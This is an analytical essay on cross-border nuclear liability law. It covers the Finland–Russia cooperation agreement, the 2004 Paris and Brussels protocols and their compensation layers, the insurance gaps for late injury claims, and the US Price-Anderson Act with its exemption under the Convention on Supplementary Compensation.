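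The liability clause, Article 10, appears in the Finnish Government's decree *Valtioneuvoston asetus yhteistyöstä ydinenergian rauhanomaisen käytön alalla Venäjän federaation kanssa tehdyn sopimuksen* (2015). The Paris Convention applies to damage in Russia if the liable operator's installation is in Finland, and the Vienna Convention applies to damage in Finland if the installation is in Russia. Both rules apply to accidents in either country, so they also cover transport between them.

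This is the Joint Protocol's scheme, adapted for two states. The Finnish ministry told the press that in practice the agreement "substitutes for the Joint Protocol". The Finnish Parliament's economic committee also concluded, in *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 28/2014 vp* (2015), that the clause produced the same result for compensation.

The account in the bill is narrower. Article 10 begins by referring to damage arising from cooperation under the agreement, and the Finnish Government explained to parliament that the clause covers damage from joint projects, including transport. An accident at Hanhikivi would have been covered, but one at the Leningrad nuclear power plant, on the Russian shore of the Gulf of Finland, might not be unless it was connected to a joint project. The paragraphs on which convention applies do not repeat this restriction, so a Finnish victim could argue for the wider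 reading. But the narrower reading is the government's own and fits the article's opening words better. The ministry and the committee seem to have overstated how much the agreement replaced.

The agreement also has no equivalent of the protocol's Article IV, which lists the articles of each convention that apply between the two groups. The agreement provides only that the convention "applies". That probably includes the rules on courts and judgments, but a defendant could argue otherwise.

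An agreement between two states also cannot bind a third, so Swedish victims of an accident in Russia could still sue in Sweden. Russia would need 14 such agreements to cover every Paris Convention state in the protocol.

The agreement also does not change the amount of compensation. Finnish victims would still depend on the very low minimum liability in the 1963 Vienna Convention. The Joint Protocol would not raise that minimum, since it too leaves each operator liable under the convention that its own state has joined.

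### What happened to the agreement

The agreement took effect on 6 April 2015 for ten years, then renews automatically for five-year periods unless one side gives notice at least twelve months before a period ends. Unless Finland or Russia gave notice by April 2024, it runs until 2030. If it ends, the duties on confidential information and on the use and export of nuclear material continue, but the liability clause is not among the provisions that survive.

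The project that had made the agreement urgent ended sooner, in May 2022, when Fennovoima cancelled its contract with the Rosatom subsidiary (Fennovoima, 2022). The company blamed long delays and the supplier's inability to deliver the plant, and added that the war in Ukraine had worsened the risks. A liability clause for joint projects has little left to apply to with the largest one cancelled, though the reactors on both sides of the border still operate.

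Russia had made a different kind of arrangement a decade earlier, when Western governments were paying to clean up nuclear waste in its north-west and wanted protection from lawsuits. In a 2003 protocol, reproduced in the University of Oregon's treaty collection, Russia agreed not to sue the donors or their contractors and suppliers over the work, and to indemnify them if anyone else did. This gave foreign companies much of the protection of legal channeling two years before Russia was in any liability convention, but it gave nothing to victims across the border. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, cooperation had stopped in practice between 2015 and 2017, and President Vladimir Putin later signed a law withdrawing from the arrangement.

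Any party can leave the Joint Protocol at any time on one year's notice, while Finland and Russia can end their agreement only when its current term expires. The protocol is nonetheless more durable, because its use does not depend on a particular reactor sale or clean-up programme. No Paris or Vienna state has left it in more than thirty years.

### Possible reasons for staying out

Cost could explain why Russia has stayed out of the 1997 Vienna text and the CSC, because both set a far higher minimum liability amount than the 1963 text and the CSC adds a shared fund. Cost is a poor explanation for Russia's absence from the Joint Protocol, which has no minimum and no fund. Victims in Paris states could claim against Russian operators, but only on the 1963 terms that Russia has already accepted. If Russian law limits the operator's liability to a fixed sum, the new claimants would share that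 sum with Russian victims, and the operator would still owe no more than that sum.

If Russia joined the Joint Protocol, Russian victims would gain more than they gave up, because after an accident in Finland or Sweden they could claim against an operator liable for at least 700 million euros. A state on the terms of the 1963 Vienna Convention benefits from such an exchange even if France, Belgium and Switzerland withhold part of the compensation.

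It also seems unlikely that Russia objects to the protocol's rules on principle, because it accepted nearly the same rules in its agreement with Finland. It did so when a reactor sale was at stake and, as the Finnish government reads the agreement, only for joint projects. This suggests that Russia is willing to accept cross-border liability when it gets something specific in return but is reluctant to accept it in general, though one agreement is weak evidence.

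As an exporter, Rosatom also benefits from its customers' membership in the Joint Protocol, whether or not Russia has joined. It is supplying reactors to Egypt and Hungary, which both belong to the Vienna Convention and the Joint Protocol. If one of those reactors has an accident, legal channeling protects the supplier from claims by victims in every state that the two treaties connect to Egypt or Hungary. This protection applies regardless of the supplier's nationality.

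Inertia may be enough to explain the early years. Russia had been eligible for less than nine years when it signed the Finnish agreement, and by then France had gone more than twenty-four years without completing its own approval. Political relations have been much worse since 2022. Russia is at war with one member of the protocol and has withdrawn from a nuclear programme with several others, so it has little reason to offer them a new commitment.

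If Russia joined, it would have treaty relations with 20 reactor states instead of 12. Finland would benefit most obviously, because its residents would have a treaty claim after any civil accident at the Leningrad plant, with or without a joint project. But they would have to bring the claim in a Russian court, and the sum available could still be very small.

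## The 2004 protocols that raised the Paris caps

While Russia stayed on the 1963 Vienna terms, the Paris Convention states agreed to make their operators liable for far more. They began negotiating in 1998, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)409-2* (2003). On 12 February 2004 they signed two protocols, one amending the Paris Convention and the other amending the Brussels Supplementary Convention. Neither took effect until 1 January 2022.

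### What changed

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's liability, power reactor | SDR 15 million | At least €700 million |
| Operator's liability, low-risk installation | SDR 5 million | At least €70 million |
| Operator's liability, transport | SDR 5 million | At least €80 million |
| Total once the installation state has paid | SDR 175 million | €1.2 billion |
| Total once all Brussels states have paid | SDR 300 million | €1.5 billion |
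| Time limit for death and injury claims | 10 years | 30 years |
| Time limit for other claims | 10 years | 10 years |

In December 2021, SDR 15 million was worth about 19 million euros and SDR 300 million about 370 million euros. The Commission describes SDR 15 million as the maximum under the old Paris text, but several governments had already imposed liability far above it. The new figure of 700 million euros is a minimum, and governments may leave liability unlimited, as Germany already did.

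Operators had previously been liable for deaths, injuries and property damage. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Proposed legislation to implement the amended Paris and Brussels Conventions* (2015), a British government impact assessment, lists four additions. Operators are now also liable for economic loss that follows from injury or property damage, lost income that depended directly on the environment, such as a fishing crew's earnings when its waters close, the cost of restoring a damaged environment, and the cost of measures to prevent or limit damage.

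The money comes in three layers. The operator pays first, up to its cap. If the cap is below 1.2 billion euros, the installation state pays the difference from public funds. All the Brussels states then share the last 300 million. The *Protocol To Amend The Convention of 31 January 1963* (2004) sets out the formula in Article 12:

State's contribution = €300 million × (0.35 × its share of the members' total GDP + 0.65 × its share of their total reactor thermal power)

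A state with 20% of the GDP and 10% of the thermal power would therefore pay 13.5%, or 40.5 million euros. A reactor stops counting once its fuel has permanently left the core and is in safe storage, so a country that closes its plants, as Germany has, eventually pays almost entirely according to its GDP. When another state joins, the shared layer grows in proportion to that state's GDP and reactors.

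France has 57 of the 92 power reactors in the Brussels states. If the number of reactors is used as a rough substitute for thermal power, France would owe about 121 million euros on the reactor part of the formula alone. It would owe this even if the accident were in France, so the other Brussels states would contribute less than 180 million of the 300 million.

### An accident costing 2 billion euros

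Suppose a reactor accident causes 2 billion euros of damage, all of it in states that belong to both conventions. The table, in millions of euros, uses the current national amounts from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

| Reactor's location | Operator | Installation state | Brussels states together | Unpaid |
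|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 700 | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Belgium | 1,200 | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| Netherlands | 1,200 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 1,700 | 0 | 300 | 0, if the operator can pay |
| Türkiye | 700 | 0 | 0 | 1,300 |

After the French accident, victims would receive three quarters of what they had lost, unless the French parliament voted more money. The Belgian cap is 500 million euros higher than the French one, but victims there would receive the same amount, because the higher cap only moves 500 million euros of the cost from taxpayers to the operator and its insurers. Dutch victims would receive more because the Netherlands has promised public money up to a total of 3.2 billion euros for accidents at its power plants.

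Switzerland leaves liability unlimited but requires the operator to hold financial security of only 1.2 billion euros. The last 500 million in the example would have to come from the operator's own assets. The other Brussels states must still contribute their 300 million. The protocol makes their money due once compensation reaches 1.2 billion, even if the operator still has assets, because otherwise they could argue that an operator with unlimited liability never exhausts its share.

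Türkiye, Greece and Portugal belong to the Paris Convention but not to the Brussels one. The 1.5 billion euros does not cover accidents in these three countries, and people harmed there by an accident in France could share only in the first 700 million. Under Spanish law, a Spanish operator owes up to 1.2 billion euros for damage in Brussels states but 700 million for damage in a state that belongs only to Paris.

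News reports have sometimes misstated the amounts. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* (2021) described the operator's 700 million as supplemented by up to 1.5 billion of public funds, which would make 2.2 billion in total. The correct total is 1.5 billion, of which public funds supply at most 800 million.

### Why the protocols took almost 18 years

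According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, two thirds of the Paris convention's members had to ratify the Paris protocol, and every member of the Brussels convention had to ratify the Brussels protocol. The European Union then added its own condition because the Paris protocol included rules on which courts hear claims.

The Paris Convention's single-court rule departs from an EU regulation of 2000, which gives claimants a choice of courts. Because the protocol amended the single-court rule, the EU had exclusive power over that part of the protocol. But only states could join, so the EU had to act through its members. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 November 2003* (2003) authorised them to sign, if possible before the end of that year.

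The joint-ratification rule is in Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 8 March 2004* (2004). Members were to take the steps needed to "deposit simultaneously" their ratifications, if possible before 31 December 2006. The words "if possible" applied only to the date, not to the requirement to act together. Members also had to tell the Commission by July 2006 when they expected their parliaments to finish. The decision explains why members had to ratify on the EU's behalf, but gives no separate reason for doing it on the same day. The most likely reason is that the EU wanted its court rules to change for all the members concerned at once.

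Slovenia was not yet an EU member when the Council adopted the decision, so it received a separate one after the target date for ratification had passed. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 8 November 2007* (2007), Slovenia was to ratify at the same time as the other states if possible.

Thirteen of the 16 signatories were in the EU, and the rule bound all of them except Denmark, which had opted out of this area of EU law. That left only Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye free to ratify when they liked, far short of the required two thirds. Switzerland ratified in 2009 and Norway in 2010, but both then had to wait for the EU states bound by the rule.

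The states bound by the EU rule could ratify only when the slowest of them was ready. The British impact assessment rejected the option of doing nothing partly because it would have stopped the rest of the EU from ratifying. The UK consulted the public in 2011 but did not complete its legislation until 2016. Italy was the last of these states to finish, and its ratification law took effect on 5 October 2020. After that, only Türkiye, which was outside the EU rule, had not finished its legislation.

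Another 14 months passed before 13 states deposited their ratifications together on 17 December 2021, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. They included the UK, which had left the EU the year before, and Denmark. The 13 asked for registration on 1 January 2022, and Türkiye followed three days later.

The EU rule explains only part of the delay. Even without it, the Brussels protocol could not have taken effect before Italy ratified, because Italy was a member of the Brussels convention. Spain ratified that protocol in January 2006, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. It could do so because the Council's decisions covered only the Paris protocol, but its ratification had no effect for 16 years. Without the EU rule, the new minimum and the 30-year period could have started as soon as two thirds of the Paris states were ready to ratify. It is unclear how many years that would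 have saved, since Italy was not the only government to miss the 2006 target by a long way.

### The claims insurers would not cover

Operators must hold financial security for whatever they are liable for, so they needed an insurer for each new kind of claim. Tetley warned in *Revised Paris and Vienna Nuclear Liability Conventions* that the longer claim periods and the cost of restoring the environment left insurers with risks they could not quantify. The British government met the same problem in its consultation. Insurers had no history of such claims on which to base a price, and they would not confirm what they would cover until they had seen the final law.

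Insurers could manage the larger sums. Britain's insurance pool, a group of insurers that share nuclear risks, raised its capacity from about 200 million euros in 2004 to 1.2 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). The European Commission's study *Increasing NTPL Capacity for the Future* found that many insurers could offer more cover than the law required of operators.

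Most of the environmental claims became insurable too. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Availability of Financial Security to Cover Heads of Damage* (2024) shows cover for restoring the environment in eight of the nine Paris states with operating reactors and partial cover in the ninth, Belgium, though some of the entries date from before 2022.

Injury claims made between 10 and 30 years after an accident remained hard to insure. Among the same nine states, only France and Sweden have full cover for them. Belgium and Finland have partial cover, and the Netherlands, Slovenia, Spain, Switzerland and the UK have none on the private market. An insurer that covered these claims would have to set money aside for decades. The British pool concluded in 2021 that this was "not yet commercially viable".

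The state where a nuclear installation is located must cover what insurance does not. The British government therefore indemnifies its operators for late injury claims, and a state-owned insurer in Spain sells reinsurance covering such claims. As a result, taxpayers now carry much of the risk of late cancers. The insurance gap slowed the work on national laws, but it could not block ratification indefinitely because governments could step in. In Britain, the insurers settled their position only two months before the joint deposit.

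### What each state did with the new minimum

The long delay mattered less for some victims than it might seem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Nuclear Liability Amounts* (2024) shows that France, Belgium and the Netherlands had raised the caps for their power reactors to the present amounts before the protocols took effect.

The increase was steepest in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Türkiye, where liability rose almost 40-fold, from SDR 15 million to 700 million euros. None of the four has an operating power reactor. Among states that have one, liability rose from SDR 150 million to 700 million euros in Slovenia and from 700 million to 1.2 billion euros in Spain.

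The UK raised its cap from 140 million pounds to 700 million euros (about 585 million pounds) on 1 January 2022, and the cap has risen by 100 million euros every year since. It is 1.1 billion euros in 2026 and will reach 1.2 billion on 1 January 2027. The insurance pool could supply the full amount at once, but it would not take some risks. The government phased in the increase because the alternative sources needed for those risks could not supply the full amount immediately.

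Finland and Sweden restrict their unlimited liability according to where the damage occurs. A Finnish operator's liability is unlimited for damage in Finland but capped at 1.2 billion euros for damage abroad. Sweden extends unlimited liability to its Nordic neighbours and to states without nuclear installations, while its treatment of other reactor states depends on what they offer in return. The British assessment listed Finland, Sweden and Switzerland as adopting unlimited liability for the first time, although the OECD's figures show that Switzerland already had it, as did Finland for damage at home. The assessment also noted that all three countries' fleets were wholly or largely state-owned. Unlimited liability may be easier to accept where the state would end up paying anyway.

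### The new amounts and Fukushima

By February 2021 the Japanese government had committed more than 76 billion dollars (about 67 billion euros at the exchange rate of late 2021) to resolving claims from the 2011 Fukushima accident. The 1.5 billion euros available under the Brussels system would cover a little over 2% of that, and the Paris minimum about 1%. Even Germany's financial security of 2.5 billion euros, the highest among the Paris states, would cover less than 4%.

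Japan has no cap, and the government provided the money needed to keep paying claims. If an accident of that size happened in a state with a cap, the treaties would guarantee victims about two cents for each euro lost. Anything more would depend on a political decision, which in the UK would need a vote in Parliament.

The World Nuclear Association argues that Japan's bill was so high because the government kept large areas evacuated for years and paid generous compensation, even where contamination was low. This may well explain part of it, but even if nine tenths of the cost came from excessive caution, the remaining 6.7 billion euros would be more than four times what the Brussels system provides. Victims also have to live with any evacuation their government orders, whether or not it is wise.

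Many respondents to Britain's 2011 consultation cited Fukushima as a reason to remove the cap. The government kept it, arguing that a cap gives investors certainty and that higher premiums could divert money from safety. The premium argument is weak, because a state can make liability unlimited while requiring insurance only up to a fixed amount, as Switzerland does. The investor argument is stronger, because without a cap a bad accident could bankrupt the company.

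The Paris states must hold a conference in 2027, five years after the protocol took effect, to consider, among other things, whether to raise the amounts. The negotiators had settled on 700 million euros by 2002, and inflation has reduced the value of that sum since.

### Do higher minimums keep states out?

Raising the Paris minimum again may make it harder for other states to join. No state outside the original 16 signatories has joined the Paris Convention since 2004. Czechia, Hungary, Mexico and Slovakia all have reactors and could join as OECD members, but have stayed in the Vienna system. None of the 13 reactor states in that system has set a fixed cap as high as 700 million euros. The United Arab Emirates comes closest with SDR 450 million. The OECD lists SDR 100 million for Hungary and the equivalent of about 49 million euros for Bulgaria, though both entries are old. The negotiators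 seem to have expected some difficulty, because the amended texts included an option for operators in some states to start with a lower liability.

All this fits the idea that high minimums deter states, but there is a simpler explanation for three of the four OECD members. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia would gain little by switching conventions, because they are in the Joint Protocol and their residents can already claim against operators in most Paris states. Most other states could not join Paris without the consent of every member, whatever the minimum.

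Switzerland is the best evidence on the other side. It had signed the Paris Convention decades earlier but ratified it only in its amended form, with the higher amounts. But the new minimum required little change, because Swiss operators already had unlimited liability and cover of a billion francs. Türkiye is a harder test, because it accepted a minimum almost 40 times its old figure while preparing to produce nuclear power. It could have left the convention instead, but neither it nor any other member did.

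The cost to operators also looks modest. Ten companies told the British government that they expected their liability premiums to rise between two and ten times, or 7.5 times on average. The government calculated that the average increase would add about £1.70 to the £95.35 cost of a megawatt-hour from a new reactor, which is less than 2%. The estimate assumes that liability cover makes up a fifth of a plant's insurance costs, and the government had a reason to find the burden small because it wanted new reactors built. But even a tenfold increase would add only about 2.5%.

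The British assessment also attributed most of the extra cost to the new kinds of damage and the wider geographical scope, and expected cover of 1.2 billion euros to cost little more than cover of 700 million. The size of the cap therefore seems not to be the main expense, and a minimum of 700 million euros is unlikely to deter a wealthy state with an established insurance pool. It could still deter a state like Hungary, which would have to raise its cap to several times its current level for treaty relations that it mostly has already.

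## The United States and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation

The United States, which has more reactors than any other country, never joined the Paris or Vienna conventions because of legal channeling, the rule that victims may sue only the operator. In the United States, each state's tort law determines whom an injured person can sue, and the federal government would not change that for a treaty. High liability amounts were not the obstacle, since American law already provided far more money than either treaty required by the time governments revised them. The United States instead helped draft the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC), which contains an exemption that only the United States could use.

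### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957, almost three years before governments signed the Paris Convention. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the act encouraged private investment in nuclear power by capping what a plant's owner could owe after an accident.

The money comes in two layers. The owner of each site buys 500 million dollars of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country contribute, whichever plant had the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at 158 million dollars for each of 95 reactors, or 15 billion in total, which brings the two layers to 15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the contribution to 165.9 million per reactor and the combined total to about 16.3 billion.

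Reactor owners pay the second layer only after an accident, in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes, so victims depend on the whole industry still being able to pay. If both layers run out, Congress must review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public in full, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*. The amount of any further compensation therefore depends on a later vote.

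By 2006, insurers had paid 151 million dollars in claims and legal expenses under the act, all from the first layer. That included 70 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The act does not stop victims from suing companies other than the operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident in Michigan, for example, a victim can sue the valve's maker and win if the state's tort law allows it. Under this system, called economic channeling, the operator's cover must indemnify the maker, so the money comes from the same two layers. In a 2001 letter on the CSC, the State Department described the result as essentially the same as under legal channeling, since only the operator's cover pays. This is mostly right for victims, but the valve maker still has to defend itself in court, which it would not have to do in a Paris or Vienna state.

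The only reason the letter gave for the United States staying out of both conventions was that they took no account of the tort law of individual U.S. states. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed in its 2006 report on the CSC that joining either convention would require significant changes to the U.S. tort system.

This seems to have been a political choice more than a legal barrier. The State Department said the country "was not prepared to alter" its tort system. The United States did accept legal channeling under the CSC for a small group of accidents that the Price-Anderson Act does not cover, mostly in waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast. An environmental statute had previously allowed claims there against ship owners, shippers and the makers of transport casks.

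### An exemption for one country

In 1989, with American support, the IAEA set up a committee to strengthen the Vienna Convention and to draft a treaty on additional compensation. The committee met 17 times over the next seven years. A diplomatic conference adopted both texts on 12 September 1997, and the United States signed the CSC on 29 September, the day it opened for signature. It did not sign the revised Vienna text.

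The CSC's annex normally requires legal channeling, but Article 2 of the annex contains the exemption. It treats a state's law as complying with four of the annex's articles, including those on the operator's liability, the amount of that liability and financial security, if the law meets three conditions. The law must impose strict liability for accidents that cause substantial damage off the site. It must require the indemnification of anyone, other than the operator, who is legally liable. It must also ensure that at least SDR 1 billion is available for an accident at a civil nuclear power plant and SDR 300 million for one at other civil installations.

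The law must have contained all this on 1 January 1995 and must still contain it. According to the State Department, only the United States met the test. Because of the cut-off date, no other country can qualify by passing a similar law later.

The test requires SDR 1 billion in compensation, or about 1.4 billion dollars. That is more than three times what the CSC requires of other members, and the Price-Anderson layers provide about eleven times that amount. The United States also has to keep these provisions in force. If Congress dropped them, American law would no longer comply with the annex, and the country would lose its CSC membership because it belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention. The CSC, which negotiators fitted around the Price-Anderson Act, has therefore made the Act harder to change. The Department of Energy (2023) advised Congress to continue the Act in a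 form that complies with the CSC.

The exemption leaves the CSC's other duties in place. The United States must contribute to the fund, give foreign victims equal access to the first layer of compensation, and leave claims from an accident in another member state to that state's courts. The State Department expected this last duty to remove such cases from every federal and state court, so an American harmed by an accident in Romania would have to sue there.

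Members can opt out of settling disputes over the treaty through binding arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and the Senate consented on the condition that the United States opt out of both.

### The supplementary fund

After an accident, the installation state must ensure that the first SDR 300 million is available. If claims exceed that, all members pay into the fund, which does not hold money in advance.

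The IAEA's text of the treaty gives the formula. Each member owes SDR 300 for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal capacity, meaning the heat they can produce, which is roughly three times their electrical output. The members then owe another 10% of the total, which they divide in proportion to their assessments for the United Nations budget:

State's contribution = SDR 300 × its thermal megawatts + its share of the members' UN assessments × 10% × (SDR 300 × all members' thermal megawatts)

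About 91% of the money therefore depends on reactors. A state with no reactors that pays the minimum UN rate owes nothing.

The convention also caps the share of the total that any member other than the installation state pays, at its UN assessment plus eight percentage points. The United States has a UN assessment of 22%, so its cap is 30%.

Suppose an accident in Japan had exhausted the first SDR 300 million just after the CSC took effect in April 2015. NS Energy put Japan's thermal capacity at about 140,000 megawatts and the combined capacity of the first four members (the United States, Argentina, Romania and Morocco) at 310,000. The United States had roughly 300,000 of the 310,000, since Argentina and Romania have only five reactors between them and Morocco has none.

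| Step | Calculation | SDR million |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity part, all members | 450,000 × 300 | 135 |
| UN part, all members | 10% of 135 | 13.5 |
| Total before the ceiling | 135 + 13.5 | 148.5 |
| US contribution before the ceiling | 300,000 × 300, plus most of the 13.5 million | about 100 |
| US contribution after the ceiling | 30% of 148.5 | 44.6 |

The United States would have paid SDR 44.6 million (about $62 million), less than half of what the formula alone would require. No other member makes up the difference, so the fund would have shrunk to about SDR 93 million ($130 million). The Senate committee's 2006 example, which used round numbers, gave almost the same result.

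The ceiling thus favored the United States at the expense of victims. The State Department acknowledged that the ceiling could make the fund smaller. It considered this acceptable because large nuclear states would probably not ratify if they faced a disproportionate bill while the treaty had few members. The ceiling rises by one percentage point once the members' combined nuclear capacity reaches 625,000 megawatts, and by another point for each additional 75,000 megawatts.

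Half of the fund is available to all victims, wherever they suffered the damage. The other half goes to victims outside the installation state whose claims the first half does not fully cover. In the Japanese example, that would reserve about SDR 46 million for people in other countries. This restriction does not apply if the installation state has made at least SDR 600 million available without discrimination and told the IAEA so before the accident.

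The reserved half was meant to attract states without reactors. In the State Department's view, the Vienna Convention had given them no incentive to join. The CSC has not done much better. Only four of its 12 members have no reactors (Benin, Ghana, Montenegro and Morocco), and all four are also in the Vienna system.

The size of the fund may be part of the reason. The State Department estimated that it would exceed SDR 300 million if all the major nuclear states joined, enough to double the first layer. The fund has grown since 2015 because Canada, India, the United Arab Emirates and the UK have joined, but China, France, Russia and South Korea have not. A state without reactors also gets nothing from the fund if an accident happens in one of those four countries.

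To enter into force, the CSC needed at least five members with 400,000 megawatts of thermal capacity between them. The United States had about a third of the world's capacity in 2001. Without the United States, states with roughly two thirds of the remaining capacity would have had to ratify, at a time when France preferred another system. The negotiators therefore had good reason to accommodate the United States. Even so, it took more than 17 years to meet the condition, which happened when Japan ratified in January 2015.

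### Why the United States ratified

President George W. Bush gave the Senate two main reasons for joining the Convention in November 2002: American suppliers faced potentially unlimited liability for accidents at foreign plants, and many victims abroad had no assurance of compensation. The Senate committee repeated both reasons in 2006.

Foreign victims of a nuclear accident could sue American suppliers in American courts. If a Romanian reactor with an American pump had an accident, Romanian claimants might have sought damages in the United States, where the Price-Anderson Act did not protect the pump's maker. Even a baseless suit could be expensive to defend. According to the State Department, the risk also discouraged major American companies from helping to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Implement CSC Treaty to Reinvigorate U.S. Nuclear Industry*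 argued that unlimited liability virtually barred American firms from competing for foreign projects.

Because the United States and Romania both belong to the CSC, American courts can no longer hear such a claim, and the victims must sue the Romanian operator in Romania.

Compensation for Americans seems to have been a minor consideration. For an accident in the United States, the other members in 2015 would have added at most about SDR 50 million, less than half of one percent of what the Price-Anderson layers provide.

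The protection for exporters, by contrast, depends on how many other states join. The committee expected the CSC to benefit suppliers and potential victims only if it attracted broad membership. It therefore attached a condition requiring the secretary of state to report to Congress on which states had joined and what American diplomats were doing to persuade others. The first report was due within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, followed by four annual reports.

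Ratification was slow even though the treaty faced little open opposition. The United States signed in 1997, but the president did not send the treaty to the Senate until 2002. The committee held its hearing in September 2005 and approved the treaty in May 2006 by voice vote, with no objection. The full Senate consented unanimously that August. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Senate also passed the implementing legislation unanimously on two occasions. The House of Representatives had still not passed the legislation in September 2007, but it became law that December.

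### Who pays the American contribution

That law is section 934 of the Energy Independence and Security Act, which appears in OpenJurist's *42 USC 17373*. For an accident in the United States, money from the Price-Anderson layers covers the American contribution to the fund. Congress wrote the rule so that joining the CSC would not increase the burden on utilities or reduce what victims receive.

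For an accident abroad, nuclear suppliers reimburse the government. The law defines suppliers as companies that provide equipment, fuel, services or technology for installations under the CSC, or that transport nuclear materials. The definition includes foreign companies that do business in the United States. Suppliers pay only if an accident triggers the fund. They can pay within 60 days of a notice or in five annual payments with interest. A supplier that does not pay faces a penalty of up to twice what it owes.

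The justification is that suppliers should pay for the protection they get. In the Japanese example, the industry's companies would have paid about $62 million between them in return for relief from unlimited claims. But the law spreads the cost across the industry according to risk, so a company could owe money after an accident at a plant it had never supplied.

This arrangement made the treaty easier to support at home. The president and the committee could tell senators that taxpayers would not pay the American contribution. Utilities had no new costs to oppose, and victims of a domestic accident lost nothing. The suppliers would have to pay, but they stood to gain the most. This probably helps explain why no senator objected, although the amounts were small enough that the treaty might have passed anyway.

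Dividing the cost among suppliers has been harder. Congress gave the Department of Energy three years to write a formula based on risk. The department asked for comments in 2010 and proposed two alternatives in December 2014. One assessed the risk of the particular goods or services a company exported, and the other the risk of the part of the nuclear industry it exported them to.

About 15 companies and industry groups commented on the proposal, according to the Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018). They supported membership of the CSC but objected to much of the plan. They found it too complex, could not predict what they might owe, and wanted a limit on any one company's payment. Some asked Congress to reconsider making suppliers pay at all, arguing that no other member did this and that it discouraged exports. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2010), which represents the industry,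 had already raised the same concern about the burden on domestic suppliers.

The Department of Energy did not recommend changing the law. It pointed out that limiting one company's payment would raise the others' payments, because suppliers have to cover the whole contribution. But it paused its plan to collect data from suppliers and promised a revised proposal. Its public docket lists no further step after the 2018 report.

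The United States owes its contribution under the treaty even if the department has no formula for billing suppliers. If an accident abroad triggered the fund before the department had finished the rule, the government might have to pay first, with no settled way to bill each supplier. The promise that taxpayers would not pay helped win support for the treaty, but more than ten years after the law passed, the government still had no way to keep it.

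### France and the United States

After 1997, the United States and France, which had the largest reactor fleets, gave other countries different advice. The United States urged them to join the CSC, while France recommended the revised Paris, Brussels and Vienna conventions and the Joint Protocol. NS Energy called the two positions "incompatible".

By July 2006, only Argentina, Morocco and Romania had ratified the CSC. The disagreement gave other governments a reason to wait to see which system would attract more members. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because the 2004 Paris protocols took slightly longer than the CSC to enter into force, even though their members had no such disagreement.

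The Fukushima accident led the United States and France to look for common ground. In September 2011, the IAEA's members adopted a plan that called on them to work towards a global liability regime. The US Department of Energy and the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, then set up a working group. The two governments' joint presentation on its work, available from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), predates the CSC's entry into force.

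After more than a year of talks, the group had found only "non-essential differences" between the treaties. It also saw no obstacle in principle to a country belonging to the CSC, the Joint Protocol and either Paris or Vienna, as Romania already did.

According to the French site Enerzine, the French energy minister, Philippe Martin, and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, signed a joint statement on 13 and 28 August 2013. They committed their governments to promoting a global liability regime based on treaty relations between France, the United States and other countries that an accident might affect. The two governments would also coordinate efforts to persuade other countries to join the improved treaties. The first step would be to bring the CSC into force.

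The statement also set out good practices for national laws. Countries should require enough financial security to compensate all victims, and should cover accidents caused by natural disasters and damage in countries without reactors. They should allow at least 30 years for claims over injuries that appear late, and have a single court hear all the claims.

France had made a concession by supporting the CSC's entry into force, and it accepted that a global regime without the United States "would not make much sense". But neither government planned to change its own membership. France did not envisage joining another treaty after the Joint Protocol, and the United States regarded the CSC as the only one it could join.

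France approved the Joint Protocol in April 2014, as it had promised. In a paper published by the United Nations (2015), France still called for the 2004 Paris and Brussels protocols to enter into force as early as possible. The Department of Energy lists the *Joint Statement on Liability for Nuclear Damage* as active, but in 2026 France and the United States still have no treaty relations on nuclear liability.

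The presentation did not explain why France would not join the CSC. Cost may be one reason, because France already owes the largest share of the reactor part of the Brussels fund and would have to contribute to a second one. France also had less to gain than the United States, since legal channeling already protected its suppliers in Paris states and, from 2014, in the Vienna states that had joined the Joint Protocol. Neither reason makes membership impossible, since the UK also belongs to the Brussels system and joined the CSC.

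### Was the exemption worth it?

The main argument for the exemption is that without it the United States would have stayed out, and the CSC would probably still not be in force. The United States has more than half of the operating reactors under the treaty, and before it joined, it had no nuclear liability treaty with any other country.

Victims in other member states lose little from the exemption. A Canadian harmed by an accident in Michigan can claim on the same terms as an American, and the money available is much more than the CSC requires. Under the Price-Anderson Act, this does not depend on what Canada offers Americans.

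One objection to the Convention is that its members have unequal obligations. Canada, India and Japan had to accept legal channeling as the annex requires, while the United States could keep its own system. Suppose a Canadian company makes a part for a reactor in Michigan and an American company makes one for a reactor in Ontario. After an accident in Michigan, victims may be able to sue the Canadian company, but after one in Ontario they cannot sue the American company. The money at stake may be small, since the operator's cover indemnifies the Canadian company. But Canada could not get the same exemption by passing an identical law, because the cut-off date was in 1995.

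A second objection is that the CSC created another group of member states. *The global nuclear liability regime post Fukushima Daiichi* (Heffron, Ashley and Nuttall, 2016) describes the CSC as "championed by the USA" and in many ways an alternative to the older conventions. The CSC's drafters meant it to include Paris and Vienna states too, but only eight of those 63 states have joined.

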